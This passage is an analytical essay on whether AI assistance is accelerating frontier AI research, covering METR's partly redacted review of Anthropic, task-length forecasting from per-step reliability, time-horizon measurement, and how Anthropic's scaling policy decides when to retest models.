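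Staff estimates are part of the evidence. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and METR calls them hard to interpret, for reasons it gave in May. Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

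A 12-fold rise in personal productivity and a twofold rise in the pace of progress can both be true, since research also has to wait for experiments. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling, but this evidence would probably also fit a 1.5-fold or threefold rise. It therefore supports the general claim that AI greatly helps research more strongly than it supports any particular number. Anthropic staff told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers, with signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

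METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up when it began in late 2025. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist builds on that point to offer a full alternative explanation. In this account, the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which took the lead because it was first to train reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's models showed no break from their trend until late 2025. That break was about the same size as OpenAI's and is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal data. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's break, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up later.

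Public scores for OpenAI fit this account. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI found the same rate for the whole frontier after April 2024, so OpenAI shows no sign of a second acceleration, even though its researchers also use coding agents heavily. Epoch AI occasionally refits the index, which can shift scores slightly. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, with all developers included, also fits this account.

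Growth in pooled figures can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased. Progress at the top of a capability index accelerates in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

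A new training method would raise the slope once, after which growth would continue in a straight line, whereas help from AI should keep raising the slope as the models get better. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which favours the AI assistance explanation, but the public cannot examine them. There is only about a year of data since the break, so much of the present acceleration could still come from the late arrival of reasoning training. METR's 80% figure therefore deserves less confidence than its finding that Anthropic has sped up.

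### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Before starting this work, METR would have found a clear acceleration surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute meant that some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Afterward, it reported no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data that was likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strongly diminishing returns, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

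This is the best-informed public statement on whether improvements inside a leading company are running out, but METR does not hold it firmly. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it says it may be missing important ones. The finding also concerns progress per month, so returns to research effort could have fallen steeply while monthly progress doubled, if the work done by AI agents grew much faster than the index. Checking this would require the figures for agent spending and headcount, which METR saw but readers cannot see.

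METR lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low if the recent rises in growth rates are real, if further automation speeds up research again, or if the AECI understates real-world impact, as it sometimes has. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. METR may also have given too little weight to causes of research progress other than AI.

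The last reason the speed-up may be an overestimate is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, which serves as the baseline, may have been unusually slow. If the baseline rate should have been 20% higher, the same recent scores would give a speed-up of 1.6 instead of 1.9. nostalgebraist's argument amounts to a specific version of this objection, in which the delayed start on reasoning models caused the slow growth.

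### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. The published case therefore rests largely on the AECI, although METR relied more on other evidence. The analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing material, so the finding most relevant to diminishing returns is one of the hardest to check.

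In the published report, Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and calls this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

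The argument is stronger for a description of a training method, which could obviously help a competitor, than for the number of tokens Anthropic's agents used each month. Knowing that number seems less likely to speed up a rival, though it might reveal where the company thinks the returns are.

METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Full publication would have let outsiders test the attribution to AI against nostalgebraist's alternative. It would not have produced an agreed number, because much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

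Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence. Brinsa's example is Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

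The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The public wording was misleading because it suggested that Anthropic could tell whether it was above or below 2. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

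thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as the price of getting any report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. That would give some outsiders the evidence without handing it to Anthropic's competitors.

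## Turning small gains into a forecast of capability

Even a forecaster with METR's unredacted report would have to convert efficiency gains into something people care about, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### From effective compute to loss

Reducible loss is proportional to *C*^(−α), so multiplying effective compute by *F* multiplies the reducible loss by *F*^(−α). With α = 0.05, doubling effective compute cuts the reducible loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much effective compute. A hundred successive improvements of 2%, which together raise efficiency 7.2-fold, cut the reducible loss by 9.4%.

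These figures depend heavily on the exponent. With the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, halving the reducible loss takes about a 1,700-fold increase. A developer that improved efficiency fourfold a year, Amodei's guess for early 2025, would need ten years to halve the loss through efficiency alone if α is 0.05, or a little over five if it is 0.093. Returns diminish strongly in either case, because the next halving would take just as long and remove only half as much loss.

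However, loss is an average over every token a model predicts, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether the model can complete a task.

### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. As in the earlier example of a 50-stage job, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*, provided that errors are independent. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

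*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When *p* is close to 1, *H* at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. The rise from 99% to 99.5% is half as large as the rise from 98% to 99%, but each doubles the task length.

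Task length can therefore keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy shrink. For the 50% task length to go from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so the gain needed for each doubling falls from 21 percentage points to 4. Pessimists have used the same reasoning to argue that even a small error rate ruins a long enough task. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made this argument from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

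The formula alone can't show what real models do, so Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested open models from two families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

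All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. The team did not try to fit a scaling law because it had at most four sizes per family.

The team then let models reason before answering, gave them a whole list of words in a single turn, and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 one in about 1,900, making them 99.99% and 99.95% reliable per step. An ordinary benchmark could not detect that difference, even though GPT-5 handled lists five times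 as long.

These results show that a tiny difference in reliability can matter a great deal. They are weaker evidence about small changes to a model, because the differences came from two large changes, model size and the use of reasoning. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, failed on lists of more than six words.

### Where the independence assumption fails

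Qwen3-32B's early failure contradicts the simple formula. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy would have lasted 69 turns, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers in the conversation. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. A model that predicts likely continuations will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

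Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of those failures resembled self-conditioning, though judging which steps are wrong in such tasks is subjective.

Errors are also correlated across attempts at the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times, instead of about two thirds.

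The model therefore fails those tasks mainly because it lacks a skill, and much less because of random slips. A general rise in reliability won't help with a task that the model always fails. A small improvement might supply the missing skill and let the model do a whole group of new tasks, or it might add none. The formula probably describes the average of many improvements better than it describes any single one.

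If a model notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 1 − *c* times the original. A model with 99% reliability per step that repairs 80% of its errors behaves like one with 99.8% reliability, and its 50% task length rises from 69 steps to about 346. Improving how well a model checks its work could therefore help much more than an equal improvement in its first attempts.

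Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to recheck the running total at every turn was not enough to prevent errors. One family did better at first, then ran out of room for text and failed sooner than it did without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. On real programming tasks, a model can run its code to see whether it works, which should make mistakes easier to find than in this experiment.

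The most serious objection to the argument is that reliability may get harder to improve. The formula converts error rates into task lengths, but it doesn't include how much compute it takes to lower the error rate. If errors per step fell only as fast as reducible loss does, halving them would take a million-fold increase in effective compute, and returns would diminish in task length too. Testing this requires data on how task length has grown.

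### What time horizons measure

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

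Under the independence formula, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The real figure should be shorter, because GPT-5 always fails even some fairly short tasks. But METR reports very similar growth trends for the two horizons, as the formula predicts.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although that level would matter most to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones. One broken task in a hundred would be enough to hide a 99% success rate.

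The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January and said that the latest models already succeeded on most of them. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart therefore gives forecasters only a rough lower limit on the best models' current 50% horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update and warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

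METR's update to its time horizon plot includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

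The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

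Equal multiples of task length do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons while models were passing through that range may be due more to the tasks than to improvement in the models.

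### How fast task length grows with effective compute

In early 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold a year before 2024. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to about 3.7-fold annual growth in effective compute until April 2024 and 11.4-fold afterwards. Dividing the logarithm of horizon growth by the logarithm of compute growth gives 0.84 for the earlier period (ln 3 / ln 3.7) and 0.95 for the later one (ln 10 / ln 11.4). Multiplying effective compute by *F* therefore multiplies the time horizon by roughly *F*^0.9.

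Under this rule, a 2% compute-equivalent gain increases the length of tasks a model can complete by about 1.8%. A hundred such gains increase it almost sixfold while cutting the reducible loss by only 9%. This supports Sinha and colleagues' main point. The errors that make models fail METR's tasks must have fallen far faster than the loss.

The rule is crude. If an index point takes 12% more effective compute instead of 17%, the later exponent rises to 1.3, and if it takes 22%, the exponent falls to 0.75. The growth in horizons also came partly from the move to reasoning models and the extra compute they use for each answer, so a small saving in pretraining may help with long tasks much less than the period's average improvement did.

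Growth seems slower on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Naam points out that the horizon at 80% success for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

Other figures from OpenAI are consistent with this. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Under the independence formula, this means task length rose 1.9-fold in seven months. A doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, would have produced a 3.4-fold rise.

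If OpenAI's effective compute grew as fast as the frontier's, the exponent for its research tasks is about 0.45, half the benchmark figure. This could be too low, because people tend to hand over harder work as agents improve. It could also be about right, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The two exponents give a forecaster a reasonable range.

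### Making the forecast

A forecast should first state its measure and baseline, because nobody could check a prediction like "the model will be twice as good." Suppose a developer adds two changes a month to its training recipe, each with a measured compute-equivalent gain of 3%. The forecaster wants to predict how efficient the recipe will be in two years, at the size of the developer's largest model, relative to a copy of the recipe frozen today.

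The measured gains then need discounts for overlap and scale. Assume that two thirds of the log gain remains when the changes work together, as in the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers by Gundlach and colleagues, and that three quarters of the remainder survives at full size. Half the log gain is left, which turns two gains of 3% a month into one. (The developer has already retested its winners with new seeds, so there is no further discount for luck.)

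The forecast also depends on how research effort changes over time. In the growth formula, with λ and β both equal to 1, the monthly percentage gain is proportional to effort divided by efficiency. In the slowing case, the developer keeps effort flat. In the constant case, effort rises just fast enough to keep the gain at 3% a month. In the accelerating case, AI tools and more computing steadily raise the monthly gain from 3% to 6% over the two years, a doubling of pace like the one METR estimates for Anthropic.

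| | Slowing | Constant | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort in month 24 (month 1 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Gain in month 24 | 1.8% | 3% | 6% |
| Efficiency after 12 months | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Efficiency after 24 months | 1.72 | 2.03 | 2.87 |
| Cut in reducible loss after 24 months (α = 0.05) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Growth in benchmark task length (exponent 0.9) | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
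| Growth in real-work task length (exponent 0.45) | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

The table covers only the gains from better methods. Growth in training compute would multiply those gains by 16 over the two years if compute grows fourfold a year, or by 9 if it grows threefold. The gap between those two assumptions (1.8-fold) is larger than the gap between the slowing and accelerating cases (1.7-fold), so a forecast of total capability needs at least as much work on the compute figure as on diminishing returns.

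The accelerating case also requires a fivefold increase in research effort. A forecaster who considers it likely should be able to say where that effort would come from and whether the developer could run enough experiments to use it.

Six months into the forecast, efficiency would be 1.18 in the slowing case and 1.19 in the constant one. With the loss and seed variation from the earlier examples, the developer would need about 50 training runs of each recipe to tell the two cases apart. After a year, the gap would be large enough that three or four runs of each would be enough. Testing too early would probably give an inconclusive or false result.

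### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should give probabilities as well as central estimates before the results arrive, then score them afterwards with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a person who reports their real beliefs. Fithian uses such rules to compare estimates of time horizons. A simple example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

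If the forecaster gives a 20% chance that efficiency will exceed 1.5 after a year, and it does, the score is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One result proves little, so a forecaster should make many such predictions and compare their average score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's rate will continue.

Recent forecasts show why the measure needs to be exact. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2. Even if AI supplied only 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI's contribution was a speed-up of about 1.7 (2/1.2), still above Greenblatt's range. His forecast was probably too low, but this is not certain because METR's range of plausible values starts at 1.3.

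The forum post that estimated 10-fold annual growth in horizons is harder to score. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. METR's November update still shows exponential growth on some tasks, but the prediction has more than a year left to come true, and scoring it would require specifying what growth rate counts as slower.

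### Why small changes need a cumulative limit

These forecasts also help a developer decide when to repeat its safety tests. Suppose a developer retests a model only when a single change raises effective compute fourfold. If effective compute grows 3% a month, it quadruples in 47 months, and at 12% a month it quadruples in about 12. Neither case would trigger a retest, even if the threshold for a single change were lowered to 20%, because each month's gain is too small.

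The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that was fully tested. For example, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run (Anthropic, 2023). It also committed the company to testing every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

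Anthropic also aimed for its tests to raise an alarm a factor of six below the level of real concern. A model that only just avoided the alarm could then gain another factor of four before the next test without reaching that level. Anthropic later admitted that its techniques could not predict the size of this buffer with confidence, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time for thorough testing.

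Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold limit and the six-month interval. It required a comprehensive assessment when either had been passed since the last model that received one. The company counted post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, so six months of them could mean a little progress or a great deal.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July and has no fourfold rule. It requires a Risk Report covering Anthropic's models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly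 greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

Without a number, this rule depends more on Anthropic's judgement. It still catches gains that build up slowly if the company publishes no analysis of minor versions, because new models are then compared with an older one. But a system card counts as a public analysis. A company that published a brief one with every small release would keep moving the baseline forward, and no release might be significantly more capable than the one before. Then only the regular Risk Reports would require the company to assess the total gain.

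A fixed calendar interval also permits more change when progress speeds up. At the frontier's average pace since April 2024, effective compute grows about 3.4-fold in six months, slightly less than the old limit. At twice that pace on a log scale, it grows 11.4-fold. A developer could avoid this by keeping both the calendar and effective-compute triggers, and by measuring the total change directly against the last fully tested model. Adding up separate estimates would also add up their errors.

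One of the current policy's thresholds for automated research is a numerical limit on the *rate* of progress. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective compute a year, so double the rate would be 81-fold a year. Under the July revision, steady progress does not count, even if AI is making up for a slowdown in everything else. A company whose ordinary improvements were running out could therefore depend heavily on AI without reaching this threshold.

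Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company cited its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than […] what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The announcement is partly a forecast, and outsiders could score it only if Anthropic published the growth rate it expects and the baseline it used.
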